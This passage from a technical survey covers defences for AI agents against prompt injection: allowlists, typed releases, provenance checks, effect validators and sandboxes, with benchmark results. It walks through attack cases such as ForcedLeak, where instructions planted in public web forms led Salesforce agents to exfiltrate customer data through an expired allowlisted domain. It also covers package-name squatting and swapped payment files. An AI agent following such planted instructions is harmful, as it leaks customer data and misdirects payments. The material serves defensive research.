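Lists built from earlier runs have a similar problem. Unlike researchers running a benchmark, the operator of a real agent doesn't know which runs contained an attack, so a successful attack that nobody notices can add its own value to the allowlist. Agent-Sentry's design allows regular updates from new runs, so this could also happen after launch.

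The fix is to identify every person and program, including automatic imports, that can change the fields the validator reads. Columns in the same table may need different treatment. The shop's customers can't change `customer_id`, but they may be able to edit a delivery note in the same row, so the validator should not rely on that note. If a list is built from past runs, a person should approve each new value before the validator uses it.

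A record can also go out of date without an attack. A former manager may remain on the list of people who can approve refunds, or a supplier may have closed an account that is still on the payment list. Outdated records are more likely when the validator reads a copy of the database to save time. The validator can query the original instead, or reject any copy older than a set limit. Entries that depend on a job or a contract should expire when it ends. These measures don't prevent a current record from changing between the check and the payment.

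Some allowlist entries are accurate but too broad. If an allowlist contains the domain of a file-sharing service, it permits every account on that service, including an attacker's. The security company PromptArmor advises Salesforce administrators to enter each permitted address explicitly and to avoid wildcards that cover sites hosting user content. It also recommends blocking images from a listed domain unless the agent needs to display them. An entry should cover only what a single trusted party controls, which may be one account or folder, and should permit only the uses the task requires.

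#### A domain that changed hands

In 2025 the security company Noma found that a Salesforce allowlist contained a domain anyone could buy. Salesforce's Agentforce platform runs AI agents that work with companies' customer records. Noma showed that instructions planted in a public web form could make an agent send customer data to an outside server. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported a severity score of 9.4 for it.

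Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which lists the sites a browser may load a page's content from, should have limited where the data could go. But the list included `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma, quoted by the trade site Salesforce Ben, said this created "a trusted exfiltration channel". The researchers registered the domain for $5, according to the security site BeyondMachines.

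The lookup worked because the name was on the list. But the list identified the domain by name, and the name was trusted because Salesforce controlled it. The entry stayed on the list after the registration lapsed, when that reason no longer held. Many of the incidents that Kim and colleagues examined also involved an assurance that no longer held.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team (*ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*). Salesforce regained control of the domain. On September 8, it also began blocking its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

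The new control is another allowlist of names, so it would fail the same way if one of its domains lapsed. Each entry therefore needs a named owner and a renewal date. Software can monitor the registration and suspend the entry if the domain expires or changes owner. The company can also keep paying for an old domain until it is on nobody's list, which costs very little.

A list of web addresses also does not remove the weakness that let a stranger's text direct the agent. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (April 2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, described further flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Capsule Security found that attackers could again use public forms to extract company data, and Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches.

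#### Package names nobody had registered

Someone can also register a name after a model has invented it. Coding agents install packages, which are libraries of code that other people publish in public registries, and models sometimes invent plausible package names. While the name is unregistered, a registry lookup finds nothing and the validator rejects the call. If someone later publishes a package under that name, the lookup succeeds and the agent installs whatever code the publisher has put there.

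The validator in this case checks only whether the package exists in a registry where almost anyone can create an entry. Checking a package's age or download count slows an attack, but an attacker can wait and inflate the count. A better record is a list of packages that the organization has approved, with the exact version of each and a cryptographic hash of its contents. A new owner then can't substitute different code under an approved name. The agent can't use a package that isn't on the list until someone reviews it, even if the package is useful.

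### Legitimate values that are missing

Salesforce's customers faced that kind of delay when the company began enforcing its new list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting service. Any domain they forgot would be falsely blocked. Agent-Sentry does worse on unfamiliar tasks for much the same reason, since a new but correct account number looks like one an attacker supplied.

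A customer may ask the refund agent to cancel an order placed two minutes ago that is not yet in the validator's copy of the database. The host can query the original database or try again shortly. For a value that no record contains, such as a supplier's new bank account, the host can hold the call and show the value to someone with authority to approve it. That person should confirm the account with the supplier through contact details the company already holds, because the email that announced the new account may have come from an attacker.

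The agent must not be able to add entries, or an attacker could ask it to extend the list before making the payment. Administrators who face many false blocks may replace precise entries with a wildcard, which brings back the coarse entries that PromptArmor warns against. If the system logs each rejected value and the record that lacked it, they can add the missing entries instead. Approving a single call need not create a permanent entry. If the supplier asks for one payment to a temporary account, the approval can cover only that payment.

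## Which argument a validated value may fill

Suppose a lookup confirms that order 4021 belongs to a customer, which supports a refund of that order. The AI support agent can also call `cancel(order_id)`, but the shop lets customers cancel orders only through a member of staff. If the host records only that 4021 passed a check, the agent can use the same number in `cancel`. The host must therefore record both the value and the argument it was checked for.

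Coding agents offer more room for this mistake. Suppose an agent reads a build log, which reports a failure in `src/parser.py`, and proposes a call to fix the file. Santos-Grueiro gives each argument of such a call its own requirement:

| Argument | Proposed value | What can authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | `edit_file` | The trusted tool registry and the task's policy |
| `file_path` | `src/parser.py` | A validated path issued for this argument |
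| `approval_state` | `approved` | A trusted approval record for this action |
| `build_target` | `src/parser.py` | Trusted policy |
| `comment` | The failing line of the log | Nothing, if the sink only stores the text |

The second and fourth rows contain the same path, and a lookup in the repository would succeed for both. The path tells the agent where to work when it fills `file_path`, but it would let whoever wrote the log choose what the build system builds if it filled `build_target`. The comment can hold untrusted text because the text has no effect at this sink. If a bot later reads the comment and acts on it, the bot's host must again treat the comment as writable context.

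### Issuing a typed release

CXI records a verdict of this kind as a typed release. Suppose the model proposes the candidate `./src/parser.py`. Trusted code resolves it against the recorded state of the repository, which gives `src/parser.py`, and the validator checks that this path is inside the area the agent may edit. If the path passes, the same trusted code issues a release that might look like this:

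```json
{
  "type": "FilePath",
  "value": "src/parser.py",
  "source": "build log 118",
  "destination": "edit_file.file_path",
  "validator": "editable_path, version 3",
  "snapshot": "commit 9f2c",
  "policy": "version 12",
  "action": "task 77, edit 1"
}
```

Before the edit runs, CXI's gate compares the release with the call. It rejects a call that puts the path into `build_target` because the destination doesn't match. It also rejects a call made after the policy has moved to version 13 because the policy version doesn't match, even if the new version would also allow the path. Trusted code must then validate the value again.

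Releases work best for narrow values, such as a path, a time interval or an item from a short list. A paragraph explaining why a change is safe can't be released, because no validator could check everything a later program might take from it. Without releases, the gate would still be safe, but the agent couldn't use the log to find the file it has to fix.

### Influence and authorization

CXI's gate tests each protected field with two predicates, `mayInfluence` and `authorizesValue`. Let Π[*f*] be the set of everything that could have influenced field *f*, and let *v* be the proposed value. The gate accepts the field only if both of these hold:

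- every source in Π[*f*] may influence *f*;
- at least one source in Π[*f*] authorizes *v* for *f*.

Suppose the log contains "use `deploy` to fix this", and the agent then proposes the tool `deploy`. The tool is in the trusted registry and the task's policy permits it, so the value is authorized and the field passes the second test. It still fails the first test, because the log influenced the choice and a log may not influence `tool`.

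The opposite can happen with the path. The release for `src/parser.py` may influence `file_path` because it names that argument. If the agent proposes `src/lexer.py` instead, and nothing else authorizes that path, the field passes the first test but fails the second. Santos-Grueiro checked eight constructed cases of field authority, including a release in the wrong field and a value that didn't match its release. The gate stopped the seven unauthorized proposals and accepted the other one.

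The first test depends on knowing what influenced a value, and searching for matching text can't establish that. The name `deploy` appears in the registry whether or not the log prompted the agent to choose it. CXI therefore assumes that a summary was influenced by everything the model could see while writing it, and the gate rejects a field whose influences are unknown.

If the model that read the log also wrote the final call, every field would count as influenced by the log, so CXI divides the work. With a commercially hosted model, one request reads the log and returns only candidate facts. Then either trusted code fills in each protected field, or a second request does so using only trusted text and the releases valid for that field. With an open-weight model, the operator can also block the model's attention to the log while it generates a protected field. The host can show what it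 sent to a hosted model, but it can't inspect the provider's internal processing.

### Argument roles in PACT

In CXI, the policy author writes a rule for each field. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, group arguments by role, meaning what each argument does, which takes less work. Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), records where each value came from and checks whether a value from that source may fill an argument with that role.

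Fan and colleagues' main example is a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page has to determine the body of the email but should not determine the recipient. A rule that makes one decision about the whole call can't enforce this distinction. If it blocks every call that contains web content, it blocks the summary, and if it permits such calls, it also permits one in which the page supplies the recipient. Fan and colleagues use the two calls to prove that any monitor with a single trust threshold for the whole call must make one of these errors.

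PACT has six argument roles: target, command, credential, content, selector and control. A target is a destination, such as a recipient, web address or file path. Content covers message bodies, summaries and reports. A selector, such as an identifier or filter, picks out an object. A control, such as an overwrite flag, changes how the tool behaves.

Values have four levels of trust, from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user's words, tool output and external text. A target must normally come from the user or a trusted constant, while content may come from anywhere. When a value combines several sources, it takes the lowest trust level among them and keeps all their origins. A value *v* with trust τ(*v*) and origins *O*(*v*) can fill an argument only if τ(*v*) ≥ τ<sub>min</sub>, the minimum trust the argument requires, and *O*(*v*) contains none of the argument's forbidden origins.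 A contract can also list obligations that trusted code must fulfil before the value is used.

The record of origins stops an attacker's text from gaining trust as it passes through other tools. If a tool reformats an address from a web page, the result may count as tool output, but the record still lists the page as an origin. In one controlled test, PACT's security fell from 100% to 80% without this history.

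A tool's contract can have one of four levels of precision:

- **L0** treats the call as a single unit and blocks it if any argument falls below the highest level of trust.
- **L1** sets one threshold for all the arguments.
- **L2** sets the requirement for each argument by its role.
- **L3** adds a way for trusted code to clear a specific failed check.

L3 comes closest to CXI's typed release. The trusted code issues a certificate that lists the failed check, the roles the value may now fill, and an upper limit on its trust. The value's origins do not change.

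When the researchers supplied the correct source of every value, security was 100% at all four levels. The share of legitimate work allowed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. PACT at L2 made no errors on 17 test scenarios. The researchers' simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions, blocked every attack in those scenarios but allowed only a third of the legitimate calls. All 17 scenarios mix trusted and untrusted arguments, which is the problem PACT was designed to solve.

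A full run on AgentDojo was harder because software had to infer the roles and sources. The benchmark contained 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Attacks resisted, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
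| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

In their main table, Fan and colleagues report that both CaMeL and PACT resisted every attack on all five models, but their text gives PACT 96.3% on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, a difference of one attack out of 27. Only one to three attacks succeeded on each model without a defence, so PACT had little to prevent. PACT's stronger result is on ordinary tasks, where its completion rate was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's.

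The roles themselves also made a small difference on AgentDojo. In a separate comparison, an agent using a uniform threshold that admitted external text completed 18.6% of tasks and resisted 92.6% of attacks. With PACT, the agent completed the same share of tasks and resisted 96.3% of attacks, again a difference of one attack. When every argument had to come from the user, the agent resisted all the attacks but completed only 14.4% of tasks.

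### Wrong roles and wrong sources

Fan and colleagues attribute most of PACT's remaining errors to the inference of roles and sources. To find a value's source, code looks for an exact match in earlier inputs, then applies simple rules. If the source is still unclear, PACT treats the value as low-trust when the argument is sensitive and otherwise uses a language model to classify the source. On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic process assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. PACT's check can therefore be deterministic and still give the wrong answer if a model got one of its inputs wrong.

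The worst of these errors gives a tool's output too much trust, since every later check then accepts it. Errors in roles matter most when they are systematic. When the researchers mislabelled half the roles at random, security was still 88.0%, partly because other policies caught some of the errors, but it fell to 40.0% when they labelled every target as content. A rule based on argument names could easily repeat such an error across many tools, because an argument named `query` is content for a search engine but may be a command for a database.

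Having a person review the roles of sensitive arguments therefore seems worthwhile. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls.

Even when PACT's roles are correct, they are less specific than CXI's destinations. In the earlier example of forwarding Ana's message to Ben, PACT would trust either name as the recipient because both come from the user. PACT also doesn't cover attacks that cause an agent to call the wrong tool with trusted values. CXI treats the choice of tool as a protected field, so the same two tests apply to that choice.

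### One value from one source

A release that names the right argument can still allow the wrong value. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that carries evidence about a value through every component between the agent and the sink. In one example, a payment agent may take an amount from an invoice if it is a whole number of cents from 1 to 20,000. If the release for a $120 invoice records only that `amount` may come from an invoice and must satisfy this rule, the agent can use it to pay $200.

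CONTINUITY's release therefore includes a digest, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the exact value, so a release for $120 cannot authorize $200, even though both amounts satisfy the rule. The release also identifies the source document, because otherwise the agent could attribute the same $120 to a different invoice. Other fields identify the person, agent, task, operation and tool, so that nobody can replay the release in another workflow. The release also includes an expiry time.

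Zheng and Yang tested the system on 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings, such as payments and email. The full system prevented harm in all 128 combinations, but 12 caused harm when the researchers removed the validation of releases. The system allowed all 300 legitimate tasks that used a release and escalated all 200 tasks that needed one but lacked it. The researchers wrote both the faults and the defence, and no language model took part. The tests therefore show that the code enforces these bindings, but they don't measure how often an attack on a real agent would succeed.

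A release can also be valid when the software has misread the source, as Zheng and Yang acknowledge. If the extracting software picks up last month's balance of $190 instead of the $120 now due, the release will bind $190 to the right invoice, task and tool. Every check will pass and the agent will pay the wrong amount. The shop could catch this with a trusted lookup that compares the amount with its own purchase order.

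A rule that names an argument's source can leave the step before that source unchecked. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can require a particular argument to come from a particular operation. In the paper's example, an agent may send Alice the public parts of a report. The address must come from a designated field in a directory lookup, and the body from a function that removes the private parts. The policy rejects identical text from another function.

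The rule for the body covered only the last operation, so the agent could run the cleaning function on an attacker's document and send Alice the result. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the function's input must come from the operation that reads the report. The policy then rejected the substitute document and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps.

### Who decided to release the value

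An attacker may also influence whether a release happens. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) addresses this in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents that labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or not. The language's `endorse` instruction can relabel an untrusted value as trusted.

In one example, an agent uses a separate model conversation to sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The category is untrusted because it depends on the email. The program maps it to a fixed list and endorses it, so the sender can influence which category the agent uses but cannot write the subject line. With *n* categories, the sender controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or two bits for four categories.

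The rule for the endorsed value's label is:

label = *pc* ⊔ ⟨*i*, *s*⟩

Here *i* is the trust level the program requests and *s* is the value's existing secrecy level. The program-counter label, *pc*, records which data led the program to this instruction. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that is untrusted if either is untrusted, and secret if either is secret.

If the program endorses the category of every email, *pc* is trusted and so is the result. If it endorses the category only when the email contains the word "urgent", the email determines whether the endorsement happens, so *pc* is untrusted and the result stays untrusted, whatever level the program requests. This is close to CXI's first test, which checks what influenced a choice as well as where the value came from.

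The rule keeps *s*, so endorsement can't make a secret value public. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that endorsing untrusted data does not weaken the calculus's guarantee about secrets.

Endorsement is broader than a typed release in that, with the labels in the paper's examples, an endorsed value is trusted everywhere. The category could therefore fill any argument that requires trusted data. The calculus allows other sets of labels, which a designer could presumably use to represent destinations, but `endorse` itself does not require a destination.

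The researchers also built an agent in the calculus and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A language model writes the agent's plan, including any endorsements, before the agent reads untrusted data. An attacker's text therefore can't prompt an endorsement, but the model may still endorse too much. When the researchers disabled endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

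With endorsement enabled, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both through an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Disabling endorsement blocks this attack but also the legitimate payment. Specifying which argument the endorsed value could fill would not have helped, because the account number was going into the argument meant for it. To catch the attack, a validator would have needed a trusted record of whom the user intended to pay.

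### Partial versions of CXI

Santos-Grueiro also compared CXI with three partial mechanisms on 20 attack cases and six legitimate ones.

| Mechanism | Attacks rejected | Examples of what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance by argument role | 12 of 20 | Calls that nobody authorized |
| Permissions for each field, with no record of calls | 10 of 20 | Calls that nobody authorized |
| Separate reading and writing, with a record of calls but no field check | 8 of 20 | Releases used in the wrong field; copied text that later gains authority |
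| Full CXI | 20 of 20 | None of these cases |

Provenance by role and the full system both allowed all six legitimate cases. The third mechanism kept untrusted text away from the code that filled in the call, but a released value could still end up in the wrong field because nothing checked its destination at the end.

The first mechanism resembles PACT, but 12 out of 20 is not PACT's score. Santos-Grueiro built all three mechanisms as approximations and says they don't stand in for the actual systems. The choice of cases also favours CXI. For example, some attacks substitute one evidence record for another, and CXI was designed to check those records. A different set of 20 attacks could change the order of the three partial mechanisms.

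## Checks that bound the effect

A typed release can show that an amount came from the right document and is allowed to fill the `amount` argument, but the refund can still be too large. Whether it is too large depends on the state of the order after the payment, so an effect-bounding validator computes that state before the payment service acts.

### A refund within the cap

The shop's customer paid $80 and has already received $50 back. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $60, and the agent proposes refunding another $45. The proposal is within the cap, but it would bring total refunds to $95, $15 more than the customer paid.

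Let *P* be the payment, *R* the refunds so far and *a* the proposed amount. The cap requires *a* ≤ 60, but the shop's rule is *R* + *a* ≤ *P*. With *P* = 80 and *R* = 50, the rule allows at most $30, while the cap would still allow $60. The validator therefore has to check the resulting total, *R* + *a*, against *P*.

A lower cap would not solve the problem. A $30 cap would stop this refund, but two later refunds of $30 would still bring the total to $110. It would also have blocked the legitimate first refund of $50. A cap can still serve other purposes, such as sending large refunds to a manager.

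Some authorization systems for agents keep a running total. *AGATE* (2026) describes one that accepts an amount only if it is within both a per-call limit and what remains of a cumulative limit. These limits are part of a permission that an operator has given the agent, so the running total presumably excludes refunds that staff make by hand. The shop therefore still needs a total for the order itself.

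The shop can also write its rule into the database as a constraint that refunds on an order never exceed the payment. The constraint then applies to the agent, the staff and old scripts that still have access. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) supports this approach by examining SQL that language models generated. When the prompt stated the constraints, the models added more checks, but the SQL became much longer and more varied. For one constraint, the average length rose from 16 words to 153. In the most extreme trial, the SQL locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert a single row.

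For the refund agent, the constraint prevents overpayment only if the host records the refund before calling the payment service. Simultaneous refunds and retries need further safeguards.

### From payload to approved change

The refund takes one addition to check. Patches, database statements and shell commands take more work, but the steps are the same:

1. Interpret the payload as the sink will, because a different parser may find a different instruction in the same text.
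2. Compute the change that the sink would make to the trusted snapshot.
3. Compare every part of that change with the allowed set.
4. Tie the approval to that exact change.
5. Let the sink make that change and no other.

In CXI, code called an adapter performs the first two steps for one type of sink, and a validator performs the third. The approval contains a commitment, which identifies one exact effect. CXI records the commitment's digest in an action manifest, together with the snapshot, the account the sink will use, the versions of the policy and adapter, and a number that identifies the action. If anyone alters the payload after the check or tries to apply it to a different repository, the digests don't match and the gate rejects the call.

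An approval tied only to the arguments gives less protection than one tied to the change they would make. *AGATE* binds each approval to a digest of the exact request, so nobody can substitute a different amount. But suppose $50 has already been refunded on an order and the host approves another $30. If a member of staff then refunds $30 by hand, the agent's arguments still match the approval, but the payment would now exceed the limit. An approval to raise the total refunded from $50 to $80 would no longer match, because the total is already $80.

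*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes a similar rule that current evidence must authorize the exact effect at the moment the sink commits it. The application has to identify that effect, so somebody still has to write code specific to each sink.

### A repository patch

A patch is text that lists lines to remove from files and lines to add. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example proposes a patch for `src/parser.py`. The adapter works out what the repository would contain after the patch and records the difference, which Santos-Grueiro calls a state delta.

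| Part of the state delta | Why the patch text is not enough |
|---|---|
| Base commit (the version the patch changes) | The same patch can produce a different file from another version |
| Canonical paths and renames | A rename can move a file into a forbidden folder |
| Digests of the old and new contents | They identify the exact contents before and after the change |
| File modes | A mode change can make a file executable without altering its contents |
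| Targets of symbolic links | A new link can redirect a later write |

The validator then compares the delta with the task's allowed set. Here, that set might include changes to `src/parser.py` and to files in `tests`, but no new links or mode changes. If the patch also edits a deployment file, the validator rejects the whole patch, because applying only the allowed part would produce a change that nobody had proposed or checked.

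CXI's repository adapter also rejects patches that disable automated tests, add commands that run during installation, write secrets or contain signs of network activity. The last rule shows the limit of a state delta, which describes the files exactly but doesn't establish what the new code in `src/parser.py` will do when someone runs it.

### An SQL statement

Suppose the support agent may edit the delivery note on the order in the current ticket. It proposes this statement, with the note's text and the order number as separate parameters:

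```sql
UPDATE orders SET delivery_note = $1 WHERE id = $2
```

The database treats the parameters as data, so words in the note can't become part of the statement. The validator parses the statement into a tree that shows the operation, table, column and condition. It accepts the update if `delivery_note` is the only column written and the condition selects only the ticket's order.

CXI's commitment for SQL also includes the database schema and the role, which is the account that runs the statement. The validator needs the schema to determine whether `orders` is a table or a stored query over several tables. It needs the role because the same statement can reach different rows under different accounts.

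If the model leaves out the condition, the statement is still valid SQL but would overwrite the note on every order. The parsed form makes the omission easy to detect. A condition such as "orders that shipped late last month" is harder to check because the affected rows depend on the data. The host can run such a statement inside a transaction, inspect the rows it changed, and commit only if all of them are in the permitted set.

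A model provider or host could try to enforce these rules while the model writes the SQL, as with schema-constrained decoding. *GRID* (2026) does this for permitted operations and for the names of real tables and columns. However, it also proves that left-to-right grammar constraints of the kind it uses cannot enforce permissions on individual columns, partly because a `SELECT` statement lists columns before it names their tables. The system therefore checks column permissions after parsing.

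The database should enforce the limits too, in case the validator misreads a statement. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) uses a read-only connection, so the database rejects writes whatever SQL the model produces. For agents that need to write, *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes row-level security, which automatically adds a condition to each query. The shop could give its agent a role that can update only `delivery_note`, and use row-level security to restrict the role to the current customer's orders. A mistake in the validator could then spoil that customer's delivery notes but not alter payments.

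### A shell command

To test the parser after editing it, the coding agent selects `run_tests` and supplies the path of a test file. Trusted code then constructs the command, including its working directory and environment variables. The host runs the command in a sandbox that has no network access and allows writes only to a temporary copy of the repository. For shell actions, CXI's commitment covers the rendered command and the sandbox policy.

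Trusted code can determine exactly which program the command starts, but the agent may have just edited the tests, so they could do almost anything. The sandbox limits their effects without anyone having to predict them.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) presents ShellPlan, a defence for agents that need to write their own commands. ShellPlan reads a command once and compiles it into a typed plan, accepting only a strict subset of the Bash shell language. For each program in the plan, it checks the arguments against a specification of what that program may do, then starts the program directly. Because no shell reads the text again, the approved plan is the one that runs.

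Li proves limits on which programs an accepted plan can start and which files it can touch. The limits hold only for programs that have specifications, and only under stated assumptions about the environment. They don't prevent a permitted command from reading files outside the workspace, a problem Li leaves out of scope.

In a test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 attempts without a defence and in none with ShellPlan. However, ShellPlan also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the models completed from 93 to 74 out of 100. With ShellPlan, the six most capable models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, while the four smaller ones completed 18 of 40. Some tasks required the agent to rewrite a command in the permitted subset, which may be harder for a small model.

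### Predicting an effect and containing it

A validator can predict an action's effect, for example by computing a refund total or a state delta. The host can contain the effect, either by withholding the permissions a harmful effect would need or by running the program where the result can be undone. A shell action usually needs both prediction and containment, because the validator can predict which program will start but not everything the program will do.

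This limitation is partly mathematical. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a particular file. A checker that never approves a harmful program must therefore also refuse some harmless ones. The limitation is also practical. *Caruca* (2025) describes a shell-script analyser, Shseer, that needs a complete specification of the effects of every command it meets. Someone must write those specifications or derive them from test runs.

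*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command whose text reveals very little about its effect. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program takes its instructions from a file in the project, so `make clean` can delete the `build` folder in one project and the source code and repository history in another.

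The CAPER system runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, then runs the command there and records its activity. It withholds the output from the agent until the decision is made. An approver receives a short report of changed files, attempts to use the network and any credentials read. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the resulting state. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

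CAPER keeps the run it examined, so the command executes only once. A second run could produce a different result from the one examined, for example if the program used the time or a random number.

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% of runs with CAPER ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the others. They also built 102 tasks in which the harmful behaviour was inside a tool the command invoked, and 102 safe versions that used the same commands. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. CAPER blocked one of the 102 safe versions.

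The researchers also tried giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects. The prediction reduced harm but not false blocks, while a report of the observed effects reduced both. CAPER's approver is a language model, so these results don't show how well a fixed allowed set would perform on the same reports. They do support giving the decision-maker, whether a model or ordinary code, evidence of what the command did.

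Containment has its own limits. One common method is an overlay, a layer that records changes to files without altering the originals. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a Linux tool named `try` that runs individual commands this way. *NaSh* (2025) points out that other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them. It proposes changing the real files and keeping the old versions so that the changes can be undone. Other programs can then see the changes immediately, but they may act on one that the user later reverses.

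Neither method can undo an effect on an outside service. CAPER therefore disables the network and reports attempted connections. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a fast rollback system for agents, which likewise restores only what is inside its sandbox. The paper suggests three approaches for remote writes: a transaction run by the remote service, holding the output until it is approved, or a compensating action afterward. A bank transfer may be reversible, but an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it. For these sinks, the host has to check the effect before sending anything.

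### A class of programs a checker can fully recognize

If a builder restricts programs enough, predicting their effects becomes practical. *SkillEffect* (Wang and Shi, 2026) describes a system that does this for memory use. A model may write a correct program that loads an entire data file and exceeds the tool's memory limit. The system replaces that program with a version that should produce the same result within a known memory limit. This is a form of effect checking, but it does not defend against unauthorized actions.

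SkillEffect's checker first parses the program and tries to match it to a computation that people have already audited. It then examines the input file, constructs the memory-efficient version and calculates how much memory it needs. A restricted interpreter runs only this version. Before releasing the result, SkillEffect runs a check specific to that computation and confirms that memory use stayed within the limit. If the program contains anything the checker doesn't recognize, SkillEffect does not run it.

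The system covers six deterministic, local, read-only computations, including totals from a CSV file, statistics from a spreadsheet and the highest-risk entries in an audit log. In tests on five of them, the checker accepted all 60 legal configurations and rejected all 500 altered proposals. The researchers generated the altered proposals themselves, so the result covers only the kinds of alteration they thought of.

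Adding spreadsheet support took 216 lines for the checker, 63 for the restricted interpreter, 197 for the code that proposes a version and 12 to connect them. The shared parts of the system barely changed, but the new checker supports only particular spreadsheet calculations. Wang and Shi say that each new computation requires its own audit, and that payments and emails would need a separate protocol because the system can't retract them.

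Checking a computation can also take as long as running it. For the test spreadsheet, checking and running each took about 42 seconds, because both had to read the whole file. For four of the other computations, each step took less than half a second.

### CXI's test results

CXI is not designed to predict what arbitrary programs will do. Santos-Grueiro tested its repository adapter on 28 fixed cases, and it gave the expected result in all of them. The test involved no language model, so it shows that the adapter handled those cases as its author intended, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce patches the adapter can't handle.

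In the 48-episode sandbox test, schema-only checking admitted all six unsafe actions. A simplified check of where each argument came from still left two gaps, one involving the contents of a patch and the other a retry. CXI blocked all six unsafe actions and allowed all six clean ones. The total of 48 is consistent with 12 actions each run under four conditions. If so, the comparison depends on only six distinct unsafe actions.

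Checking an argument's source is not enough when its content will change something, as a patch does. A useful patch often has to draw on an untrusted bug report, so the host can't require every line to come from a trusted source and must instead check what the patch would change.

The largest test used live models in 400 code-editing episodes:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
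| The model's output did not parse | 73 |
| The output parsed, but CXI did not authorize its effect | 61 |
| The authorized change ran, but the task failed | 35 |

Agents completed 57.75% of the tasks safely. Of the 327 episodes where the output parsed, CXI executed changes in 266 and refused to authorize the effect in 61. The preprint doesn't separate those 61 into harmful and legitimate changes, so the proportion can't serve as a false-block rate.

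Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes (unauthorized executions) in the 400 episodes. Since the author also wrote the policy, the result means that nothing that violated the author's own rules got past the gate. If the policy allowed any edit under `src` and an agent added code there to delete customer records at midnight, CXI would count the edit as authorized.

Zero escapes is good evidence that the gate ran only approved effects in these episodes. But the preprint doesn't claim that its validators are complete, and the result doesn't rule out harmful effects that the policy's author overlooked.

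### Effects outside the model

Many sinks trigger further actions that don't appear in the payload. Adding one line to a list of software dependencies can cause the next installation to run an install hook, a command supplied by the package's publisher. Pushing a branch can start an automated build that has access to deployment credentials. Updating a database can activate a trigger, a stored procedure that changes other tables.

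Webhooks, which are messages a service sends automatically when a record changes, can cause effects at another company. For example, if the shop marks an order as refunded, a webhook may cause the warehouse to cancel the replacement. The payment would be correct, but the customer would not receive the promised replacement. Even a comment can cause a bot to open a ticket if the bot reads it.

Under CXI, a field counts as harmless data only if the adapter demonstrates that the sink treats it that way. To apply this rule, the builder has to find out what else reacts to each write. The validator can then include those reactions in the effect, or the host can disable them for the agent's account. The gaps in Santos-Grueiro's own policy audit included payloads wrongly classified as ordinary data.

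Running a command in a sandbox doesn't reveal every delayed effect. A command can do no harm during the run but leave behind a script that runs at the next build. CAPER's approver has instructions to look for such changes, but CAPER can observe only what happens during the run. A stricter host could forbid writes to any file that other programs execute automatically, but this would also block some legitimate maintenance.

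### False declarations

Some gates read the tool provider's declaration of a tool's effects instead of computing them, which is much easier when an agent uses dozens of outside services. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) lists undeclared side effects among the types of mismatch between tools and their descriptions. Its example is a tool described as a file search that also changes a folder's permissions so that every user can modify it.

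Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues formally verified the core of their authorization language, but they assume that each tool performs only its declared effects. If a declaration is wrong, the proof still holds for the system it describes, but the real tool can have effects that the proof doesn't cover.

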